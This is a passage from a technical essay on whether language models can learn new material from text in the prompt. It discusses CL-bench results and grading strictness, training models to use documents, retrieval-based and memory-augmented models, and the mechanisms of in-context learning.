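3. include Safety_request_airspace(), which the safety module makes compulsory
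4. fill in the drone's number and the destination

Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the invented function but left out the airspace request. It also left both D-998 and Sector 4 out of its pseudocode. It passed two of the four rubrics, so it failed the task.

Dou and colleagues conclude that models can easily consult documentation to detect a violation, but struggle to find what they need for a complex task. The airspace request supports this, because the model only had to look for the name of the operator's function to reject it, but to include the request it had to realise that a rule applied to this flight although the operator hadn't mentioned it. Looking up a formula differs in the same way from recognising that a problem about three cities calls for an eigenvector.

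The missing drone number is a different kind of error. The number was in the operator's request, not in the documentation, so leaving it out was a careless mistake and is weak evidence about whether the model had learned the SDK. CL-bench measures both kinds of error together.

### Stated rules and laws hidden in data

In the first three kinds of task, the context states the rules and the model applies them. In the fourth, the model often has to work out a law from data, and scores were about six points lower. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that inferring laws is harder for models than applying them.

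That is plausible, but results vary widely within the category. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks with experimental data, above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%. The category's low average comes from observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 17%, and from simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%. Running a simulation can mainly involve following stated rules for many steps. The category's contexts are also 60% longer than average, and scores on CL-bench fall as contexts get longer.

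Some of its tasks involve no new law at all. One context lists the positions of an electron as it spirals through a magnetic field, and the user asks at what angle the electron entered. If the field points along the z axis, the angle follows from the first step in the data, in which the electron moved 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ sideways and 12.75 × 10⁻⁵ along the field:

tan θ = 6.49 / 12.75 ≈ 0.509, so θ ≈ 27.0°

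GPT-5.2 found the correct angle but failed the task because it didn't give the units of the positions or explain why it had assumed that direction for the field. The instructions asked for a brief justification, so the rubric was not arbitrary. But the physics is in any introductory textbook and only the numbers were new to the model, so this failure is no evidence that GPT-5.2 couldn't learn from the context.

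### Ignoring the context and misusing it

Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer can contain more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Share of failed answers | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubao 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55% | 56% | 66% |
| Misused something in the context | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| Wrong format | 35% | 40% | 46% |
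| Refused to answer | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Better models both ignored and misused the context less often. As a share of all tasks, ignoring fell from about 57% for Doubao 1.6 to 42% for GPT-5.1, while misuse fell from about 55% to 47%. Among failed answers alone, ignoring became less common but misuse stayed about as common. That doesn't mean models got no better at applying what they read, because better models had fewer failed answers.

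More reasoning before answering made only a small difference. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks on its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7% on its highest. Kimi K2 gained the most, at 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse on several kinds of task. This is surprising, because a model that reasons for longer has more time to check its answer against the manual. Perhaps the models used the extra time to work on the question as they had first understood it, instead of looking for rules they had missed.

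### Is the grading too strict?

*ContextGuard* (2026) points out that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements. The low scores might therefore reflect the grading more than the models' ability to learn.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, on a medium reasoning setting, solved 22.6% of the tasks but passed 76.0% of the individual rubrics. The rubric pass rate makes the model look much better, but some rubrics are easy to pass without understanding the context, such as one that only requires a certain tone.

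If a model had a 76% chance of passing each rubric, independently of the others, it would pass all 17 on a typical task less than 1% of the time (0.76^17 ≈ 0.009). GPT-5.1 did far better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in some tasks. Strict grading also makes progress hard to see. Under the same independence assumption, a model would need to pass about 96% of the rubrics to solve half of such tasks.

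GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single rubric. If one failed rubric per task had been allowed, its score would have risen from 22.6% to about 37%. Strict grading therefore explains a good part of the low score, but the model failed at least two rubrics on more than 60% of the tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then separated content rubrics, which concern the facts and conclusions in an answer, from specification rubrics, which concern whether the answer follows a local rule about form, procedure or a required action. They classified 55% of the rubrics as specification, 23% as content and the rest as ambiguous. In three-quarters of the near misses, the single error was against a specification rubric.

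Many of the specifications are the rules that the model was supposed to learn, so failing them isn't merely a formatting error. For example, a manual for logging events requires the log to contain the exact flag Sequence_Gap_Warning if an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but doesn't write the flag has failed to apply the manual, and a program that searched the log for the flag would miss the problem. Validation checks and special cases like this one are the largest group of specifications, at 43%. Rules about tone and role make up only about 1%.

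Specifications weren't especially hard for GPT-5.1, either. It passed about 77% of the rubrics on them, averaged over the kinds of specification that Zhong and colleagues list, compared with 76% of all rubrics.

### Writing the rules down first

Zhong and colleagues found that 95.5% of the specifications could be traced to the context or the task, but only 23% could be inferred from the user's question alone. They also tried twelve existing methods, including several that retrieve relevant passages and several in which the model criticises its own answer, and none raised the score by more than a point. The gap between the two percentages helps explain why retrieval made so little difference. A search based on the question tends to find passages about the question, but the rule that matters may be elsewhere, such as in a section on safety.

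Their own method has four steps. The model lists everything the context requires of a valid answer, writes an answer, checks it against the list, and corrects it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. Using a list from a different task lowered the score below the starting point, so the gain depended on having the right task's rules. But the prompts also contained sample lists from other CL-bench tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from showing the model what CL-bench's graders tend to check.

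The lists covered 94.4% of the specification rubrics that Zhong and colleagues checked, and hardly ever contradicted them. This fits poorly with Byrnes's explanation that a model would fail with a linear algebra textbook because the sentences would make no sense to it. A model that can extract nearly all the rules from a manual has presumably understood most of its sentences. But a student can copy "the determinant must not be zero" into a list of requirements without knowing what a determinant is. And even with these lists to work from, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks, so stating the rules was much easier than producing an answer that obeyed all of them.

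### Newer models

The models in the original test are now about a year old. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) gives scores for several newer models, both on that test and on CL-bench Life, a companion test with 405 tasks based on material such as group chats, game records and document revision histories.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6% | 21.5% |
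| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.3% |

Scores have risen more within each model family than the best overall score has. Kimi K2 solved 17.6% of CL-bench and Kimi K3 solved 27.0%. Tencent's HY 2.0 solved 17.2%, and its successor Hy4-preview solved 27.6%, although Tencent helped create the test and may have focused on it more than other companies did. All four models in the table are Chinese, and the strongest American models would probably do better. Still, the best score's rise from 24% to 28% is slow compared with progress in mathematics and programming over the same period.

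CL-bench Life is less relevant to textbooks, because its difficulty comes from messy material rather than unfamiliar knowledge. But the same weakness appears there in more recent models. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. In one task, a user provided fifty chess games and mentioned that they weren't comfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asked which moves they should have played, and all four models answered in chess notation. On average, the models passed 81% of the rubrics whose wording mostly appeared in the user's final request and 67% of the others.

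Qi and colleagues had the models turn each request into a checklist and a set of questions about the material before answering, then check the answer against quotations. This raised the average score from 14.6% to 21.0%. When they tested the parts of the method separately on GPT-6 Luna, most of the gain came from instructions that were the same for every task, such as to include every item that qualifies and to take account of later corrections. A model that improves this much from general advice on answering carefully could already understand the material.

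### Training models to use a document

If using a manual is a skill, a model might learn it by practicing with other manuals, as Šnajdr and colleagues' model did with dictionaries and grammar passages. Two groups have tried this with CL-bench.

In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had strong models generate 705 contexts and 4,179 questions with answers and rubrics. A teacher model, which wasn't given the correct answers, then wrote out its reasoning for each question, starting with the rules it needed from the context. If it failed, Jin and colleagues showed it one rubric it had missed and let it try again. From the successful attempts, they chose the reasoning that would be easiest for a smaller student model to follow, and fine-tuned the student on it.

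A student model with 4 billion parameters improved from 9.1% to 12.9% on CL-bench, and one with 3 billion improved from 3.0% to 7.6%. Training on the answers alone added only 0.3 points for the larger student. Training on reasoning from a teacher model that had seen the answer made both students slightly worse, probably because that teacher was justifying a known answer instead of working it out from the context.

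The gain is real but less solid than the averages suggest. Jin and colleagues found that the larger student solved 143 tasks only after training and 83 only before it. Those 83 were nearly half of the approximately 170 tasks it had solved before training. Many of the successes before and after training were probably lucky, as one would expect if a model usually gets most of a task right and only occasionally all of it.

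The AllSpark Team got a larger improvement using real documents. They found that contexts written entirely by language models tend to be simple and repetitive, and that training on them helps little. But a model may have read real documents in training and can then answer from memory, so the team had a model rewrite 3,515 public documents, including technical standards, court opinions and company filings, with different names and figures, new section numbers and shuffled lists. A model that had answered questions about one well-known standard perfectly from memory scored nearly zero on the rewritten version.

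Next, a teacher model answered each question twice, once with the rewritten document and once without. The AllSpark Team kept a question only if three conditions held, where p is the share of rubrics the answer passed:

- p with the document was at least 60%
- p without the document was at most 30%
- the difference was at least 40 percentage points

This filter uses a version of the open-book and closed-book comparison to choose training material. About a third of the questions failed at first. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 questions, the filter raised the CL-bench score by 1.4 points.

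A model with 35 billion parameters then trained on about 9,600 examples of the teacher's reasoning and answers, and its score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning, with the share of rubrics passed as the reward, raised it to 24.6%. The teacher, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters and scored slightly lower, at 23.9%.

The training questions followed CL-bench's own categories and used the same kind of rubrics, so the student had practised for this particular benchmark. It improved less on CL-bench Life, from 8.4% to 13.8%. But other results suggest that it had learned something more general. Before reinforcement learning, its score had already risen by 14 points on a test of following instructions and by 5 points on a test of understanding long documents. Its score on a test of factual knowledge fell by 2 points. The student had never seen CL-bench's manuals during training, so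 it had improved by getting better at using whatever document was in the prompt.

This complicates the choice between training and a textbook, because the student learned how to read from its training, and that knowledge is in its weights. An experiment with a single textbook could fail because the subject can't be learned from a prompt, or because the model has had too little practice learning from prompts. An experimenter could tell these causes apart by first training the filtered model on manuals from other fields.

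### New languages for models that can already program

Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, managed only single lines of Python and small edits to the examples it was given. Gemini 3 Pro had never seen the drone SDK, but it already knew what a function is and what it means to call one, so it only had to learn the names of the SDK's functions and the rules for using them. Its answer was wrong because it left things out, not because it misunderstood what a program is. The comparison is very loose, since Gemini is far larger and more modern and had documentation instead of bare examples, but the two models were clearly not attempting the same kind of learning.

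However, knowing how to program doesn't guarantee success with a new language or library. GPT-5.1, which programs well, solved only 24% of the tasks in CL-bench's rule-system category, which includes invented programming languages. The AllSpark Team's results also suggest that programming and learning from documentation are partly separate skills. Their training raised the student's CL-bench score by 11 points in all, while its scores on two programming tests stayed the same or fell slightly.

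The clearest evidence about familiarity comes from other rule systems. Every model in the original test solved more than 29% of the tasks on applying laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on a new mathematical formalism. An invented regulation still uses ordinary notions such as permits, deadlines and exemptions, which appear in thousands of real laws that a model was trained on. A new formalism may give its symbols meanings that never appeared in training. These tasks are the part of CL-bench most like Byrnes's linear algebra test, and he would predict the low scores. The scores are weak support for his view, though, because mathematics leaves little room for error, and the models might have failed many of these tasks even if they had learned the formalism in training.

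Familiarity with the field is not enough either. In a second set of legal tasks in CL-bench, the model advises on a complicated case by weighing evidence and identifying whose interests are involved. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on these than on applying regulations. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the professional judgement that legal advice takes, whereas a model can look up the provision it needs in regulations, much as in a reference manual. The law is fictional in many of the advice cases too, so the gap probably comes from how much the model has to do after it finds the rule.

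Prior knowledge can also do harm when a new system closely resembles a familiar one. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model reads a dishwasher manual but answers partly from general knowledge about dishwashers, making assumptions the manual doesn't support. A model would be prone to the same mistake with a programming language that looked like Python but numbered list items from one instead of zero. A programmer who knew only Python might make it too, but someone who had never programmed wouldn't have the habit of counting from zero.

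Three invented languages could separate these effects. The first could be Python with new names for everything, the second Python with a few of its rules reversed, and the third a language based on an unfamiliar model of computation. Each would need a manual of the same length and quality, and the exam would ask for the same programs in all three. If models did badly only with the second language, the problem would be old habits, and practice in following documents should help. If they failed only with the third, that would be much better evidence for Byrnes than any of CL-bench's scores, because they would have shown that they could follow a manual when the concepts were familiar.

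## How much knowledge can be kept outside the weights and retrieved?

Each CL-bench task comes with the right manual already in the prompt, but a working doctor or engineer has to find the right page in a whole shelf of books. Retrieval gives that job to a program, which searches a stored collection of text and puts the best passages into the prompt. If retrieval worked well enough, a developer could train a fairly small model to read and reason, and keep most of the facts in the stored text.

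### From a textbook to a prompt

*Performance of Publicly Available Large Language Models on Internal Medicine Board-style Questions* describes a typical system built on the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. The researchers dropped the first 170 pages, which held the table of contents and similar material, and split the rest into chunks of 750 characters, a little over 100 words. Neighbouring chunks shared 150 characters, so a sentence cut off at the end of one was likely to appear whole in the next.

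An embedding model then converted each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an exam question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the prompt. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, a common measure of similarity is

similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₕpₕ

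where h is the number of entries in each vector.

A larger library has to be searched in stages. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a library of 380 billion words, split into 1.9 billion passages. At 768 numbers per passage, the uncompressed vectors alone would take up more than five terabytes, so the system first searches compressed vectors for up to 1,000 candidates. A stronger embedding model then ranks those, and the top three or ten go into the prompt, with the best one last, next to the question.

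A language model can't use a page that the search never finds, so the choice of embedding model can matter a great deal. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* tested embedding models by using them to search a board-review book for the explanations of ten questions. A model specialised in medicine found the right explanation for four of the questions, and a larger general-purpose model found it for nine. Ten questions are too few to rank the two models reliably.

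### Borrowing the next word

Another method, the nearest-neighbour language model or kNN-LM, leaves the prompt alone and changes the prediction. It stores every token in the library along with a vector for the text that came before it. When the model has to predict a word, the program finds the stored places where the preceding text was most similar and notes which word came next in each. It then blends the two predictions:

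P(word) = λ × P(word, from the model) + (1 − λ) × P(word, from the neighbours)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. In the sixth book, the Prime Minister learns of a mass breakout, and the model has to predict where the prisoners escaped from. The closest stored passage, from the fourth book, is about a man an official sent to Azkaban, the wizards' prison. To use invented numbers, suppose the model alone gives "Azkaban" a probability of 2%, the neighbours give it 80%, and λ is 0.5. The blended probability is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 41%.

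The model only has to represent the two passages similarly enough for the search to match them, which it can do without having learned what Azkaban is. A model with the passage in its prompt, by contrast, has to process the passage and infer what it implies.

### Moving most subjects out of the weights

To reduce legal risk, Min and colleagues trained SILO, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, only on text that was out of copyright or under permissive software licences. More than half of this text was code and over a quarter was legal text, so the model's weights held little information about most other subjects. They kept copyrighted and private text in a datastore, from which they could delete any document on request.

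The comparison model was Pythia, which is similar in size and which other researchers had trained on a broad collection of text. The two training sets differ in many ways, so Pythia is not an exact match, but it serves the same purpose. Both models are scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

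| Text to predict | SILO alone | Pythia alone | Gap closed by kNN-LM | Gap closed by a passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 13.1 | 210% | 58% |
| News | 23.3 | 12.0 | 135% | 58% |
| Emails | 13.2 | 6.9 | 116% | 68% |
| Code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 23.0 | 75% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 9.1 | 52% | 8% |
| Grant abstracts | 19.2 | 11.1 | 52% | 9% |
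| Books | 19.3 | 12.6 | 28% | 10% |
| Average | 19.0 | 11.3 | 91% | 27% |

The last two columns are recovered shares, measured in perplexity instead of exam marks. The 91% average depends on clinical notes, news and emails, where SILO with its datastore beat Pythia. Those kinds of text probably contain a lot of repetition, because doctors use stock phrases, people quote earlier emails, and newspapers print the same agency story. On Wikipedia and grant abstracts, which are closer to a textbook, kNN-LM closed only about half of the gap.

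Putting a retrieved passage in the prompt is closer to Byrnes's experiment, but with SILO this closed less than a tenth of the gap, partly because the test was a hard one for this method. The system chose a single block of text by counting shared words, and SILO had not been trained to use such blocks. The model also had to predict every word of an article, and most of those words could not be supplied by any other article. Retrieval is much more likely to help with a question that has one short answer.

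Min and colleagues also made retrieval easier by building a separate datastore for each kind of text, so the search never had to pick the right subject. Pythia also improved with a datastore, and stayed ahead of SILO on some domains. To find out why, they replaced parts of SILO with parts of Pythia. Replacing the model that makes predictions from its own weights helped a lot, while replacing the one that represents text for the search helped only a little. SILO could apparently find similar passages in subjects it had never trained on, but the predictions from its own weights still limited its performance.

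"SILO Language Models" also tested the Harry Potter books one at a time. With the other six in the datastore, SILO's average perplexity on the tested book fell from 17.4 to 12.9, compared with 10.1 for Pythia, which had probably trained on that book. When the datastore held other books but no Harry Potter, SILO's average was 16.5, so most of the benefit came from names and phrases particular to the series.

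### Training a model to look facts up

SILO can search a library but was not trained to rely on one. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to rely on a database from the start. They first had a language model mark the specific facts in Wikipedia and store 54.6 million of them, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769.

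In the training text, each marked fact follows a database query. Zhao and colleagues mask the loss on the returned value, as Rathi and Radford did with medical words, so training teaches the model to write the query but not to memorise the value. When the trained model writes a query, a program inserts the value and the model continues the sentence.

Models' limited capacity is a good reason to keep such facts outside the weights. *KARLA* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the largest of Zhao and colleagues' models, with 382 million parameters, could hold about 764 million bits, or 14 bits for each fact in the database. That is slightly too few to identify one day in the past two centuries, which takes about 16.

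Zhao and colleagues asked this model for short biographies and measured the share of its statements that a trusted source supported. They also had it complete factual sentences.

| Model | Supported statements in biographies | Sentences completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Same size, trained with lookups | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same, with the database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
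| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model nearly matched Llama 2, which is about 18 times larger. This comparison somewhat favors the small model, because it had trained only on Wikipedia, while Llama 2 had trained on the web at large. A fairer comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained without the database, and the gain on biographies is still large.

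Switching off the database tests whether facts leaked into the weights. The model still completed 38.5% of the sentences, so some facts probably had leaked, but others are easy to guess. For example, one sentence gives a man's name and year of birth, and the model has to supply the word after "is an Indian", which is "actor".

The lookups did not lower the model's scores on five tests of basic language understanding. But the design covers only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value. The database could hold a definition of "eigenvector" but not the ability to see that a problem calls for one. Zhao and colleagues say ordinary retrieval is better suited to long explanations and questions that combine several sources.

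### How much a bigger library helps

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, gave several models a library of 1.4 trillion tokens to search. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose steadily with the size of the library. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using less than a tenth of the library, beat the 13-billion-parameter version with no library.

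On MMLU, a harder exam that covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law, a larger library steadily raised scores, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. On MedQA, a harder exam made up of medical licensing questions, only the weaker Llama 2 model benefited much. Shao and colleagues suspect that these exams need more reasoning and that their library had too little medical text, which would be the easier problem to fix.

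A searchable library is hard to compare with training data when the two contain different text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, drew both from the same collection of web pages. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied how much text each one trained on and how much it could search. A library with one token per parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, typically gave 91% of the largest gain.

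A library of pages the model had already trained on gave 72–92% of the benefit of a library of new pages. Retrieval therefore helped mostly by repeating text the models had already trained on. The unfiltered twin in the linear algebra example gains from its textbook in the same way.

Singh and colleagues also calculated how much extra training would match the improvement from retrieval. Below about five training tokens per parameter, retrieval was a poor substitute for more training. Above that, each token in the library helped as much as several extra tokens of training. This is partly because further training helps less and less, so it takes a lot more training to match even a small gain from retrieval. Still, the threshold suggests that a model has to learn a certain amount before a library helps it much.

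Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in larger models with more training. A passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable option, and telling the right answer from the wrong ones seems to take knowledge or skill that the small models lacked.

### Exams that need reasoning

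Lyu and colleagues challenged the view that retrieval helps only with facts. They thought earlier libraries had been too narrow or full of poor web pages, so they combined carefully filtered web pages with textbooks and other educational material, mathematics, and research papers. They removed paragraphs that closely resembled the exam questions. The table shows scores for two versions of Llama. MMLU Pro is a harder form of MMLU, and MATH consists of competition problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a web search.

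| Exam | 8 billion, no library | 8 billion, library | 70 billion, no library | 70 billion, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

So retrieval can help with hard exams. It helped a good deal on MMLU Pro, where it closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model and the larger one. It closed only about a third of the gap on MATH and less than a tenth on GPQA physics. The larger model did slightly worse on all three parts of GPQA with the library, although Lyu and colleagues found that another reasoning model, QwQ, improved from 58% to 63% on a selection of GPQA questions.

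Educational text was the best single source for MMLU Pro, raising the smaller model's score to 47.4. On MATH it made no real difference (45.9), while a collection of mathematical web pages and proofs raised the score to 52.7, possibly because such pages contain many worked problems. Examples also helped more than explanations in the Kalamang experiments. A worked problem similar to a test question can raise the score without the model learning any new mathematics, and removing near-copies of the test questions wouldn't remove these similar problems.

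Lyu and colleagues then tested how much a perfect search could help. For each question, they chose from 100 retrieved passages the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 on MMLU, MMLU Pro and a set of standardised exams, slightly above the 70.1 that the 70-billion-parameter model averaged without a library. No real system could choose passages this way, because it requires the answer key. Some of the improvement is also luck, since a few of the 100 passages will push the model towards the right option without containing relevant information. But even if luck explains half of the improvement, choosing the right passages still raises scores considerably.

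### Looking up medicine

Textbooks help a model most on exams that cover what textbooks contain. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored 77% on the medical parts of MMLU when it could search textbooks, better than with any other single collection. Textbooks helped little with two sets of questions based on research findings, for which the model needed PubMed, a database of research papers.

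Recall and reasoning are harder to separate. *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical exam questions, labels each question as recall or reasoning. In one part of the exam, models were about 5 points less accurate on the reasoning questions. They had no textbook to search, and repeating the exam with one would show whether a textbook narrows or widens the gap.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence. In the study, 18 medical experts checked what a system retrieved for 100 questions from patients and 100 exam cases against a list of the facts that a good answer to each must include. The 16 best passages together contained 54% of these facts for the patients' questions but only 28% for the exam cases.

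The difference makes sense, because an exam case typically describes a patient's symptoms and leaves the reader to work out the disease. A search for the symptoms finds pages about many diseases. Someone who suspects the right one can search for its name, but they have already done much of the reasoning. The linear algebra student who doesn't recognise an eigenvector problem similarly doesn't know what to look up.

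Overall, only 22% of the passages were relevant, and the search made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factually correct fell from 68% to 62%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only 12 answers out of 200 and the experts often disagreed about factual accuracy. The evidence is clearer that the models left out information they would otherwise have included. When the search missed a necessary fact, the smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, stated that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% when it had no passages.

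Kim and colleagues then improved the system by rewriting each search query with the help of a rationale, a first attempt to reason about the question, and by training a filter on experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested did better with this system than with the ordinary one. But the two strongest did no better with it than with no retrieval, probably because they already knew most of what the library contained. Both improvements also put medical knowledge into the search. A model trained without medicine would struggle to write a useful rationale, and could hardly have judged the passages in the experts' place.

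### What survives when a model shrinks

The case for a small model with a large library is stronger if a model needs fewer parameters to use facts in its context than to recall them from training. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this by pruning, or deleting weights from, four trained models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They recorded how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by 5%.

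| Task | Weights they could delete |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 30–40% |
| Answer from a passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answer from a passage that contradicts what the model learned | 70% |
| Learn a rule for sorting lists of numbers from 32 examples | 60–70% |

A pruned model might still benefit from having learned to read at full size, so they also compared models that had been small from the start. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion one reduced accuracy from memory by more than a twentieth. With a passage in the prompt, even switching to a 6.7-billion model reduced accuracy by no more than a twentieth. They suggest that storing facts takes parameters in proportion to the number of facts, while one fairly small mechanism may handle many kinds of in-context learning.

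This is good evidence that looking up an answer takes fewer parameters than remembering it, but weaker evidence about competence. The passages contained the answers, and the sorting rules, though new, involved only four numbers at a time. None of the tasks required a model to learn a concept from one page and use it on another.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports a much worse result for small models. When a 7-billion-parameter model was given a passage containing the answer to a question it couldn't answer alone, it was right only 15% of the time. Adding a passage also made it get 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. In most failures, the model's answer had little to do with the passage.

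These figures are probably too low. Pandey counted a passage as suitable if it contained the words of the answer, so any passage that mentioned Paris counted for a question whose answer was Paris, even if it didn't answer the question. Some questions also required facts from two passages. Accepting longer or partly matching answers would raise the 15% to about 21%. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' small nanochat models averaged 77% when given the passage each question was written about. Small models can use a passage that clearly answers the question, but they are easily confused by one that doesn't.

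### A small core with a large library

Several researchers have proposed building models around this difference. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small model that did well at mathematics after training on only 40 billion different tokens, and suggests combining a compact core for reasoning with a separate store of facts. The model doesn't have this store yet. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) keeps facts that may change in an external store and adds a gate that accepts or rejects what the search returns. If the gate rejects it, the model answers without it.

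Storing facts outside the weights is promising. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, lookups more than doubled the share of supported statements in a small model's biographies, although about two-thirds were still unsupported. A developer can correct or delete a stored fact without retraining the model. A developer could also let only trusted users search a separate library of hazardous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested.

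The objection to keeping knowledge outside the weights is that a model needs knowledge to search well and to judge the results. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, each model wrote its own query by rephrasing the exam question, then searched 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and similar documents. A model that had never learned cardiology could rephrase the question but would be poor at picking out the detail that mattered. Kim and colleagues' exam cases and Lyu and colleagues' perfect search both suggest that this is much of the difficulty.

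A model could get around the problem by searching repeatedly, looking up unfamiliar terms and using the results to write better queries. On the selection of GPQA questions, a system that let QwQ search repeatedly scored 63.6%, hardly better than the 63.1% from Lyu and colleagues' single search. But QwQ had already learned a good deal of science in training, so it had little need to learn vocabulary from its searches. Repeated searching might help a filtered model much more.

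The embedding model complicates any test of this. Most embedding models were trained on text from every field, so a filtered model that used one would still benefit from training on the domain that was filtered out. SILO's search worked fairly well without an embedding model trained on the domain, but it only had to find passages with similar continuations, which is easier than finding the disease that explains a set of symptoms.

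An experiment could separate a model's ability to find the right textbook pages from its ability to understand them. It would need two models, identical except that one was trained without medical text. That model would take the same medical exam three times, using pages from one textbook found with its own queries, pages found with the other model's queries, and pages chosen by a doctor who hadn't seen the answers. If it did well only with the doctor's pages, better search could make a small model work without medical knowledge in its weights. If it did badly even with those pages, the missing knowledge would have to go into the weights.

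## Why does reading a text differ from being trained on it?

Reading a page and training on it begin the same way. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, which produce activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it works. In training, an algorithm then adjusts the weights very slightly and discards the activations, so the page leaves only a small change in how the model will process any later text. The model builds competence over a great many of these steps.

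When a model reads a page in its prompt, its weights stay the same, and its activations for the page remain available while the page is in the context window. These activations record the page in much more detail than training on it would, but they are temporary, and the model has to interpret them with weights that were set before it read the page.

### Looking back at the page

The model uses its record of the page through attention, which resembles a retrieval system's vector search but runs inside the network. For each new token, an attention head (one of many small units in a layer) computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every earlier token, and takes information from the tokens that match best.

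Some attention heads copy tokens from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions a film director called Daphne Barrington, and "Daphne" appears again a page later. One head has already marked "Barrington" with the information that "Daphne" came just before it. A second head, called an induction head, attends to the token with that mark and makes "Barrington" the likely next word. This works for names that never occurred in training, because the heads only match and copy. This copying probably accounts for a good part of filtered models' success on look-up questions.

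The number of layers limits how much a model can work out at once, since each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If a theorem depends on a definition that depends on another definition, the model has to work out the earlier definition before it can use the later one. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, gets around this limit because each written conclusion goes back into the first layer as text.

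### Choosing among familiar tasks

A model can also continue a pattern of examples when the answer isn't in the prompt to copy. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that it does this by working out which of the tasks it met in training the examples come from. On this view, in-context learning approximates Bayes' rule:

P(task | examples) = P(examples | task) × P(task) / P(examples)

For example, suppose a learner knows only three rules for turning one number into another, and sees the examples 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. Each rule gives its own answer a probability of 90% and each wrong answer 1%, to allow for typing errors. The first example fits all three rules, so only the second changes how probable each rule is.

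| Rule | Probability beforehand | Answer for 3 | Probability after both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double it | 60% | 6 | 2% |
| Square it | 30% | 9 | 97% |
| Add two | 10% | 5 | Less than 1% |

Now suppose the real rule was to double the number and then add three if the original was odd, which also gives 4 and 9. The next example, 5 → 13, fits none of the three rules the learner knows. It counts against all three equally, so squaring stays at 97%. The real rule started with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so the learner will answer 49 for 7 when the right answer is 17.

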